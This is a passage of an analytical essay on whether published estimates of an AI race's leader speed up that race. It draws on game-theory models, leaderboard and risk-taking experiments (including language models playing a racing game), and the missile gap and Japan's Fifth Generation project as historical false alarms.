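Roussel and colleagues name these three situations Trust, Preemption and Subversion. Trust has the structure of Jervis's Stag Hunt. In a fourth, Safe Harmony, C is so high that both states pause whatever the other does. The table shows that a new lead estimate can change the states' choices even when nobody changes their mind about the danger. If analysts cut the reported gap from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader gives up its pause and joins the race. If they then cut it to zero, a joint pause becomes possible, but so does a joint race.

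Roussel and colleagues think that people's estimates of C are rising, and that a self-interested moratorium may be closer than critics assume. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. These are evidence of growing concern, but not of what value the officials who would order a pause put on C, or whether those officials think the danger outweighs defeat. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised several of the letters and campaigns for a prohibition. In the model, C is an objective quantity that is the same for both states, even though Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on what they perceive.

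*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", which arises when players disagree about whose AI is more likely to go wrong. A developer convinced that only its own system would be safe has a reason to hurry, whatever the estimated gap between it and its rivals.

### Rivals who can answer each other

Armstrong's teams choose only once, whereas real companies watch each other for years, slow down, speed up and retaliate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed of development at any moment, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced company is beyond what safety research can handle, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

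If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh find. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium but "pacing" is, meaning that the company in front waits for safety research, or its rival, to catch up. In a middle range both are equilibria, so the same two companies could end up racing or pacing depending on what each expects the other to do. Talk should therefore have the most influence in this range.

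The older conclusion that knowing a rival's capability is a hazard applies when everyone moves once. In repeated play, that knowledge becomes a condition for holding back, because restraint relies on the threat that a rival will notice cheating and respond. Suppose that companies can hide their internal models for a period L before release, and that safety research moves at a fraction g of full speed. A company that cheats by moving at full speed can then build a lead of L × (1 − g) before anybody reacts. If g is one half and the lag is six months, that lead equals three months of full-speed work. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, who could follow progress inside the companies.

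This works only if the knowledge arrives promptly and covers unreleased models. A leaderboard of released chatbots meets neither condition, and may lead readers to overlook models that a company is holding back.

When competitors can respond to each other, it also matters whether each believes the other would ever stop. In a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can stop for good, but each may suspect that the other is a "crazy type" who will carry on regardless. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster with certainty, even when both companies are rational and would prefer to stop together. Race framing that depicts the other side as incapable of restraint undermines this trust. Better monitoring can also backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because each company then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before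 stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. The incentive to stop first returns only when detection becomes very fast.

The size of the gap can also matter for agreements. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a leader shares some of its technical knowledge and the laggard in return gives up a dangerous line of work. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such an agreement can prevent a race only if the gap falls within a middle range. Two governments might therefore give up on a workable agreement because an estimate of the lead was wrong.

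### Assessments that come from inside the race

Most of these models do not include a source for the information that competitors receive. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they fix in advance who knows what, although real states show off their weapons, hide them and spy on each other. People who publish claims about an AI race are often competitors or want something from one.

The earlier example shows what the competitors would like each other to believe. Take again an enmity of 0.8 and a true gap of 0.1, and suppose that only the laggard falls for a reported gap of 0.3. It chooses a safety level of 0.075, and a leader that knows this can win with 0.175 instead of 0.125. Now suppose that only the leader falls for it and chooses 0.375. A laggard that knows better can win with a safety level just under 0.275, when it would otherwise have lost. So leaders have a reason to boast and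 laggards have a reason to look weak. (The risk of disaster is 82.5 percent in the first case and about 72.5 percent in the second, both lower than with the truth. It was only when both sides believed the exaggeration that the risk rose.)

In this model, neither competitor gains by making the race look closer than it is. Yet American companies and officials have often warned of a narrow and shrinking lead. Their audience may explain this, since a company that warns a parliament about a foreign rival is asking for money, contracts or lighter regulation, none of which are in the model. The model also leaves out some of the ways boasts can backfire, as when Soviet claims about missiles helped to speed up the American programme.

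The models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out money, which is a more serious limitation than it may seem. They fix capability, c, before play begins. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that such races are too short for states to expand their budgets greatly, but AI companies have been competing for more than a decade, and their budgets have grown enormously. In both models, an alarming report can only make competitors more or less careful with what they already have. The equations cannot represent a legislature that responds by doubling the research budget and so raises c.

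## What competitors do when they can see their rank

The models described so far assume that competitors work out the best response to a gap and then act on it. Evidence of what people actually do when they can see who is ahead comes from experiments and records of real contests, mostly in sport, university laboratories and online competitions. Some of these studies measure how much risk competitors take and others measure how hard they work. Both matter because a competitor who has fallen behind may take bigger risks or may stop trying.

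### A race game for pairs of volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han report on a game in which pairs of people recruited online played companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, which makes nine rounds on average. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

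Unsafe development also earned a player 1.4 points more per round than Safe, whatever the rival did. But it risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. This risk equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Someone who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine under the 60 percent maximum had a 40 percent chance of a setback. Setbacks could only happen to players who won or tied, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe without risking one. Throughout the race, both players could see each other's previous move, earnings, risk and progress.

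Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time.

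The findings about rivalry come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, which the researchers undertook after these predictions had failed. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. If the rival had, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607). For a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, that is a rise to about 65 percent.

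The effect of position was weaker. When the analysis adjusted for each player's first move, the coefficient for each step of lead was −0.296, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Without that adjustment, it was −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). Both figures apply only to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. Estimates for the other cases require adding the other terms in the adjusted analysis.

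| Own last move | Rival's last move | Coefficient for each step ahead | Odds of choosing Unsafe, for each step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | 26% lower |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | 8% lower |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 | 19% higher |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 | 23% higher |

Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the relationship reversed, and those ahead were more likely to choose it again. Since players chose Unsafe more than half the time, the lower two rows probably describe most of the decisions. In simpler versions of the analysis that ignore these combinations, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but not significantly so. In the preregistered statistical model, neither position (p = 0.064) nor the rival's last move (p = 0.057) was significant at the 5 percent level.

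The paper's title therefore claims more than the data support. There is moderate evidence that people answer a rival's recklessness with their own, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Position could still have an effect that the data don't reveal. Players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders included the people most inclined to choose it, which would mask any extra caution that came from leading. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results are associations and don't isolate the effect of one move on the next. The experiment also can't show how publishing the standings affects behaviour, because every player could see them.

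### Language models in the same game

In August 2026 the same two researchers and a group in Ho Chi Minh City published *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which used a version of the game for AI players. Seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic raced against copies of themselves, and the researchers compared 60 players per model with the human volunteers. They also fitted a statistical model to each group's decisions to see which of five facts best predicted a player's next move: the player's own last move, the rival's last move, the gap, the maximum risk and the round number.

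| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice (share of predictive weight) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | The gap (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | The rival's last move (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | The maximum risk, which almost fully determined its choices |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stood out |
| Humans | 56% | The rival's last move (48%) |
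| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | The maximum risk (35%) |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | The rival's last move (34%) |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | The maximum risk (40%) |

The last column is only a rough guide, since the predictions were poor for humans and for both OpenAI models. Still, GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as the human players but did not share their tendency to follow the rival. The humans also played in more varied ways. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the humans, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

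In races between three to five copies of a model, rank had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal occurs because copies that often choose Unsafe tend to end up in front. GPT-5.4-nano, with no such description, chose Unsafe between 84 and 87 percent of the time whatever its rank.

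The description of the executive mattered far more than rank. Changing it from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling a model what kind of character to play is closer to giving it an order than to showing it a newspaper article, so this result does not show that the framing of a race matters more than the reported gap.

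It is also unclear how well the models could keep track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. A model with the same weakness could be choosing its moves without having worked out whether it was ahead. The study offers only indirect evidence about human competitors, but it shows that responses to rank can differ greatly even when the rules, payoffs and visible positions are the same.

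### Risk just behind the leaders

Weightlifting offers better evidence about experienced competitors with a lot to gain. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two lifts and announces a weight before every attempt. A heavier weight counts for more if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail. The announcement therefore shows how much risk the athlete has chosen, separately from how well they then perform. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) used the records of 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Because ranks change a good deal during a competition, the study could compare the same athlete's choices at different ranks on the same day.

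Risk-taking was lowest among the leaders, rose to a peak at sixth place, and then declined. An athlete in sixth place announced a weight at least 1.8 kg heavier than the same athlete would have in first place, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Below seventeenth place, athletes took no more risk than leaders did. Genakos and Pagliero estimate that an extra kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the added weight reduced the sixth-placed athlete's chance by only about two points.

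Athletes seem to have responded to what they could gain or lose. The two largest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second place and between third and fourth, where the medals stop. The distance to rivals also mattered. Compared with athletes who had close rivals on both sides, those with a rival close ahead and nobody close behind announced 1.2 kg more, and those with a rival close behind and nobody close ahead announced 1.2 kg less. The overall pattern fits the race model in which laggards gamble if they are capable and wait if they are weak.

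Leading also seemed to make athletes perform worse. At a given weight, an athlete was at least 10 percent more likely to succeed when ranked sixth than when ranked first. Genakos and Pagliero think psychological pressure is the most likely reason, because success rates were also lower at more prestigious competitions and tiredness explained little of the difference. The formal race models leave out this effect.

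Not every contest shows such effects. Theory predicts that in a two-stage tournament, the winner of the first stage will try harder in the second, leaders will sabotage their rivals, and those behind will gamble at the end because they have nothing to lose. A natural experiment in which professional teams began such a tournament on unequal terms supported none of these predictions.

### When a leaderboard makes people work harder

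The weightlifters, like the players of the race game, could always see their rank. To measure the effect of publishing the standings, researchers need to compare contests where the standings are visible with contests where they are hidden. Lemus and Marshall (2020) did this in two ways in *Dynamic Tournament Design*. They used Kaggle, a website where companies and public agencies offer prizes for the most accurate predictions from a set of data. Teams can submit as many attempts as they think worthwhile, and a public leaderboard shows everyone's scores as they come in.

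The economists Lemus and Marshall first studied 57 Kaggle contests with prizes of $1,000 to $500,000 and an average of almost 900 teams. All of the contests had leaderboards, so they built a model of how teams decide whether to try again or quit, fitted it to the data, and used it to calculate what would have happened if each team had seen only its own scores. They estimated that the leaderboard increased the number of submissions by 21 percent on average and the best score by 1.7 percent.

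In their model, a leaderboard can keep a strong team competing and lead a weak team to give up. Without it, a strong team with a good score might stop too early because it didn't know that others had done better, and a weak team might carry on because it didn't know it was behind. The extra submissions came mainly from strong teams, while the estimated fall among weak teams was too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Leaderboards increased participation most where an attempt was expensive relative to the prize and where strong teams' scores varied widely, so that the lead changed often. In about a fifth of the contests, the model implied that the leaderboard had made the best score worse.

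In the second test, Lemus and Marshall divided 220 students at the University of Illinois into 44 contests of five and offered a $50 gift card for the best predictions in each. Half the contests, chosen at random, had a leaderboard. These received about 39 submissions each over ten days, compared with about 8 in the others, and their best scores were also higher.

This is a huge effect, but rank may not be the whole cause. The students without a leaderboard received no feedback at all, so they didn't know how good their own predictions were either. In the calculation for the 57 large contests, teams always knew their own scores, so the figure of 21 percent is probably the better guide to the effect of seeing rivals' results, although it depends on the model's assumptions. Harder work had no downside in either test, and nobody could get ahead on Kaggle by skipping a safety test. The results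 therefore show that publishing ranks can speed up a contest, but leave open whether it makes the competitors less careful.

### The discouragement effect

An experiment at Purdue University, reported in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022), found that a leaderboard can also reduce effort. Each of 96 students received $10 per contest and competed against one other student. In each of ten periods, a student could pay $1 for an "innovation" whose quality was a random number, usually low but occasionally very high. Whoever had the best innovation at the end won a $10 prize. Each student played eight contests seeing only their own results and eight in which they also saw the leading score, so the comparison isolates the effect of information about the rival.

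With the leaderboard, pairs bought 7.54 innovations per contest, compared with 8.50 without it, a fall of 11 percent. The incentives in the final period explain why. Another innovation costs a tenth of the prize, so the follower should buy one only if it has at least a 10 percent chance of beating the leading score. In this experiment, where the average innovation scored 8, that meant a leading score below 18.4. The leader is already winning, so it gains from another innovation only if the follower is likely to overtake it. By the paper's formulas, the leader should buy only if a single innovation has at least a 45 percent chance of beating its score, which meant a score below 6.4. Between 6.4 and 18.4 only the follower should keep buying, and above 18.4 both should stop.

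The students bought more attempts than this theory predicts, but they followed the same pattern. In the final period, when the leading score was 15 or less, 63 percent of followers and 20 percent of leaders paid for another attempt. When it was higher, 39 percent of followers and 6 percent of leaders did.

In what economists call the discouragement effect, a competitor that sees little chance of catching up stops trying, and the leader can then relax too. A report of a large lead would then be partly self-fulfilling, because the laggard would give up and stay behind. But it would also make the race less intense, as people who hope that accurate assessments can calm a race would expect. Earlier experiments that Hudja and colleagues review also found that followers may drop out or reduce their effort when overtaking is hard. In one of them, feedback changed when people worked but not how much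 they worked in total.

The length of the contest may explain why the Purdue and Kaggle results differ. Hudja and colleagues deliberately chose a contest in which their theory predicted that a leaderboard would reduce effort. The same theory predicts that a leaderboard will increase effort if the contest is long enough, because a follower with plenty of time left has a better chance of catching up. The effect of a published gap may therefore depend on how much time competitors think they have. If so, a large gap would discourage a laggard that expects the race to end within two years more than one that expects it to last twenty. The students, however, could only buy another attempt or stop. They had no equivalent of the Unsafe option, which lets a desperate laggard move faster by taking more risk.

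News about rivals can also change people's minds about whether the goal is possible. In an experiment by Deck and Kimbrough, described by Hudja and colleagues, players didn't know whether the innovation they were looking for existed. They innovated more when they couldn't see rivals' results, because seeing others fail made players more doubtful that there was anything to find. A rival's success, such as OpenAI's o1, should have the opposite effect.

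### When an organiser should say nothing

If leaderboards sometimes increase effort and sometimes reduce it, a contest organiser needs to know what to reveal and when. *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) derives the best policy for an organiser who has a single prize and wants to maximise total effort. In the paper's model, each player works towards a breakthrough that may never come, and work gradually becomes less productive. The organiser decides how to award the prize and what to tell the players along the way.

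The best policy has two phases. In the first, the organiser tells the players nothing, so those who have already succeeded don't know it and keep working. In the second, the organiser tells players as soon as they succeed and lets them stop, while the others carry on until a deadline. The prize works like a raffle in which an early success earns more tickets than a late one, which gives players a reason to work hard during the first phase.

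This feedback is about a player's own success rather than rank, because in this model an organiser can never get more effort by telling players how their rivals are doing. If a player would be willing to keep working after every possible piece of news about rivals, the player must also be willing to keep working without any news. The expected gain without news is an average of the gains after each piece of news, and since each of those is zero or more, the average can't be negative.

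Information about rivals did increase effort on Kaggle, but this doesn't contradict the model's result. On Kaggle the best final score wins, whereas the organiser in the model can choose whichever prize rule draws out the most work. A leaderboard may well help a contest whose prize is badly designed.

AI development has no such organiser. Nobody sets the prize, anyone can publish a ranking, and a company usually knows whether its own model works. Governments that worry about safety would also not want companies to compete as hard as they can, and Ely and colleagues don't consider how to slow a contest down.

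### From contests to companies and states

Of the five links from a published claim to a faster race, these studies mainly test the third, changed behaviour. The race game also gives some evidence on the fourth, a rival's response. The first two links, publication and belief, were part of the design, since players saw true standings on a screen or a scoreboard and had no reason to doubt them. Even Kaggle's leaderboard, which uses only part of the test data, had a correlation of 0.99 with the final scores. Unlike a weightlifter in sixth place, a minister who dislikes one estimate of who leads in AI can quote another. Publishing a disputed estimate may therefore change behaviour less than these experiments suggest.

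The rules of these contests were also fixed, and players knew what the prize was, how the contest would end and what each move cost. In AI, companies and governments have to estimate all three, and talk of a race can change their estimates. They can also raise more money, restrict a rival's supply of chips or negotiate a limit, which the players could not do. A volunteer in the race game, for example, could not ask for a bigger budget after falling behind, and could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed fee.

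Another difference is that one AI developer's mistake could harm everybody, whereas a setback in the race game affected only the person who had taken the risk, and a failed lift affects only the athlete. Fernández Domingos and Han list this difference among the limits of their study.

In the race game, what the rival had just done predicted a player's behaviour better than the gap between the players did. Companies may react in the same way. If so, a report that a competitor has skipped its safety tests could do more damage than a report that it is two months ahead, and evidence that the competitor is being careful could do some good. This inference is tentative, because the result was exploratory and the stakes were small, but it suggests that rankings of capability leave out the information that competitors respond to most.

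The weightlifting and Purdue results also fit the models' prediction that close and distant rivals respond differently to news of a gap. The overall effect of publishing a gap would therefore depend on how many competitors are close and how many are distant. None of these studies shows what happens when competitors believe a false ranking.

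## Two false alarms: the missile gap and Japan's Fifth Generation project

At least twice, the United States has spent heavily to catch up with a rival that was behind it. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States was. In the early 1980s, many believed that Japan was about to take the lead in artificial intelligence. A government whose rival really is ahead may simply be reacting to the rival's technology, but in these cases there was no lead, so the response must have come from the belief in one.

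The test is imperfect because both alarms grew out of real successes. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips, but people drew the wrong conclusions about missiles and AI. People who never believed an alarm may also have found it useful, so it matters who believed it and what they already wanted to do.

### Five hundred bombers become five hundred missiles

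On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. In December they brought the date forward to between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961. The projected difference became known as the missile gap.

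The figure of 500 was older than Sputnik. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the episode, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of where the figure came from. In July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new Bison bombers flying over Moscow at an air show. US Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They estimated from the factory's floor space how quickly it could build more, added a second factory they expected to follow, and arrived at about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. By American calculations, the Soviet Union would need roughly that many to attack the United States successfully. The analysts believed such an attack was its main aim, so the forecast seemed to confirm what they already thought.

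CIA economists then studied the tail numbers in photographs of the bombers. They found planes numbered 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 5 to 9. The factory was apparently building bombers in batches of five, whereas the Air Force had assumed ten. After Sputnik, the agencies dropped the bomber forecast but kept their assumption about Soviet aims. According to Kaplan, the Air Force analysts essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the same number.

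The intelligence agencies had very little evidence about how many missiles the Soviet Union was deploying. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote in a briefing note of February 1961 that the evidence was so fragmentary that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the missile was too dangerous for them to stay silent. The note appears in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Biggs's bank depositors act on doubtful rumours for the same reason. The agencies also decided that a lack of firm evidence of missile sites did not mean there were none.

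Estimates of how many launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961 fell as that date approached:

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | US Air Force | US Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | As many as 500 missiles | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the main range |
| August 1960 | No agreed figure | About 200 | About 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
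| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |
| Later analysis | 4 | | |

The last two columns show how closely the estimates followed the interests of the agencies that made them. The Air Force would operate the American ICBMs, and a large Soviet force justified a large American one. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same budget, so they had a motive to estimate low. All the agencies were supposed to work from the same evidence, but the August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but few people at the CIA took their figures seriously at the time.

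### Who believed in the gap

The estimates were secret, so the public learned about the gap from leaks, speeches and Soviet propaganda. In November 1957, weeks after Sputnik, a committee of outside experts led by Rowan Gaither gave President Eisenhower a secret report. It warned that a Soviet attack could destroy American bombers on the ground and called for much more military spending and a programme of fallout shelters. Its main points reached the newspapers in December. Kaplan notes that the committee's members could not have known how little evidence supported the missile forecasts.

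Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who hoped to become president, pressed for the report's release. One of his informants was Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the company that made the Atlas missile. In August 1958, Symington took Lanphier to see Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Lanphier insisted that the Soviet Union had carried out many more ICBM tests than the six the agency had counted. He argued that, in Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable, so a country that would soon have 100 in service must have done more than six. Over the following months, Dulles's staff used the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion, that the count of tests was right and the forecast of 100 missiles had to be wrong.

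The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the alarm worse in February 1959 by announcing that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". The CIA accepted this as fact in papers that year. Laggards in the formal model gain by looking weak, but Khrushchev needed to look strong because he was trying to force the West to give way over Berlin.

Even careful analysts could be misled if they saw only some of the estimates. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. RAND's strategists then relied on Air Force figures, which were higher than everyone else's. They tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles and thought they were being cautious, unaware that some agencies expected only 50. RAND's Albert Wohlstetter argued in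 a widely read article of January 1959 that American bombers might not survive a surprise attack. He dismissed simple comparisons of missile numbers, but his argument relied on the same pessimistic forecasts.

Eisenhower was not convinced that there was a missile gap. At his request, an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, had looked into what became of the earlier bomber gap and reported that its forecasts had relied on a series of false assumptions. The president also had photographs from the U-2 spy plane, but nobody in Congress knew the plane existed, so he couldn't explain why he was so confident. In 1959 the defence secretary had said that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. When Dulles presented lower figures to the Senate in January 1960, Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, wanted to know why the administration had changed its "yardstick".

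John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign. At the time of the election, the main forecast for mid-1961 was still close to 140 to 200 Soviet launchers. The CIA concluded that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It blamed the shock of Soviet successes and the public comparisons between forecasts of Soviet forces and American plans. The agency had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it has a fair point, because the estimates covered only the Soviet side. Politicians and journalists turned them into a race assessment by comparing what the Soviet Union might build with what the United States had so far planned.

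### Four launchers

The controversy also increased the pressure for better intelligence. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 that Gary Powers was flying in search of missile sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. In August, the first fully successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights had. By the following summer, satellite photographs had shown that many suspected missile sites were either not missile sites or still in the early stages of construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had already told them that the missile gap was a hoax.

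In September 1961 the agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to their estimate of Soviet missile strength. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published in the State Department's historical series, estimates that 10 to 25 launchers could fire at the United States. Later analysis, which Bird and Bird reproduce, found only four in mid-1961, the same number as a year earlier. The forecast for mid-1963 had been 350 to 450, but the actual number was 91. The United States was ahead by 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959.

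The first Soviet ICBM was powerful, but crews could not keep it fuelled for long and it needed enormous support facilities. The analysts concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and to hurry a smaller successor into service. So by the time American alarm peaked, the Soviet Union had already decided against mass deployment of the missile Americans feared.

Four days after the revised estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, reported that the Soviet Union had well under 50 ICBMs. The Air Force still dissented. Some of its officers had earlier argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a claim that photographs of empty fields could not disprove.

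### Would the Americans have built the missiles anyway?

After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen long-range weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. It also expanded scientific education and student aid. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) lists NASA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) among the institutions that date from this period. Much of this was a reaction to Sputnik itself and would probably have happened without any forecast of Soviet missile numbers.

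Some of the weapons programmes were also older than the alarm. The United States already had a schedule for deploying Atlas missiles when the first forecasts of 500 Soviet ICBMs appeared. Kaplan's account suggests that the military's interests influenced which warnings it acted on. The Air Force accepted advice to spread its bombers across more bases and keep some of them in the air, which wore out aircraft and strengthened the case for new ones. It rejected hardened shelters for the bombers. Officers objected that shelters might cost ten billion dollars and might not work, but Kaplan thinks the real reason was that shelters would have weakened the case for a larger bomber force.

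If belief in the missile gap had been the only cause of the American build-up, the build-up should have stopped when the belief was corrected in 1961. The United States still went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, far more than a comparison with the Soviet force of 1961 would have justified. Gresham, a writer on military history, reports that the head of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and missiles, had pressed for 10,000.

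Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed such a large nuclear arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. His testimony is valuable because he helped decide the size of the force. But he was referring to fears about what the Soviet Union might build in future, which outlived the missile gap, and by 1967 he wanted to restrain the arms race. The missile gap alarm probably made the American programme faster and larger, but it is much harder to argue that the country would have built no large missile force without it.

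### The Soviet response and Wohlstetter's objection

There is little sign that the Soviet Union responded to the American build-up in the first few years. The number of Soviet launchers rose from 4 in mid-1961 to 38 a year later and 91 in mid-1963, but this growth came mainly from a second generation of missiles whose development had begun in about 1958. The analysts of September 1961 also thought that Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred launchers all along. Much of the increase would therefore have happened whatever the Americans did.

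An accurate assessment may have provoked Khrushchev more than the false missile gap did. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States had far greater nuclear strength than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had few ICBMs, but it already had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe from Soviet territory but not the United States. In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles of this type to Cuba, which put the United States within their range. Historians still disagree about how much he wanted to correct the imbalance and how much to protect Cuba. If the imbalance was an important motive, an accurate assessment that reassured Americans also frightened the Soviet leader into taking a dangerous risk.

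American analysts failed to foresee a much larger Soviet build-up later in the decade. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* of March 1963, they judged that the Soviet Union was unwilling to accept inferiority but was not trying to match American numbers. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* later admitted that the estimates of the 1960s had missed how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. This is the best evidence from the missile gap of a rival's response, because it describes the Soviet effort in relation to missiles that the Americans had actually built.

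In a 1974 article in *Foreign Policy*, Wohlstetter used these underestimates as his main evidence against the idea of an arms race. He compared the Pentagon's forecasts during the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that the forecasts had usually been too low. He also argued that American spending on nuclear forces, adjusted for inflation, had fallen since its earlier peak. If Americans had been underestimating their rival and spending less, exaggerated fear could not have been driving an endless arms build-up.

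The CIA's admission supports him on the forecasts, and his argument is a good reason not to treat the missile gap as typical of the whole Cold War. But an exaggerated fear could still have enlarged the American programme in 1961 and led the Soviet Union to spend the rest of the decade catching up, even if American analysts were by then underestimating Soviet forces. This is hard to establish because Soviet leaders who wanted equality for their own reasons would have built many of the same missiles anyway. The low forecasts may also have been self-defeating, if they made Washington more comfortable about limiting its force while the Soviet Union caught up.

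### Japan's plan for a thinking computer

Twenty years after the missile gap disappeared, the United States had another technological rival in Japan, an ally. In October 1981, Japan announced a national project to develop highly innovative computers for the 1990s (Warren, 1982, *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*). They were called the "Fifth Generation" because they were meant to follow four earlier generations, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, simple integrated circuits and densely packed chips. Japanese planners wanted computers that could reason from stored knowledge and understand speech and ordinary language. To make them fast enough, they planned to have many processors work on a problem at once.

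After visiting Japan, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan was about to take over another American invention, as it had with consumer electronics. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), other computer scientists derided Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but Congress treated him as a prophet. He told a House committee that reasoning machines were inevitable, and he recommended DARPA as one of the agencies that could meet the challenge.

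Feigenbaum had a stake in whether his warning was believed. DARPA had funded his research for years, and he had co-founded two AI companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which later won contracts under DARPA's new programme. He may still have been sincere, since the Japanese project was real and Japan's success in memory chips made the warning plausible. But a published research plan is weak evidence that a country will achieve its goals, just as a satellite launch was weak evidence of 500 missiles.

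### Selling a programme with a rival's name

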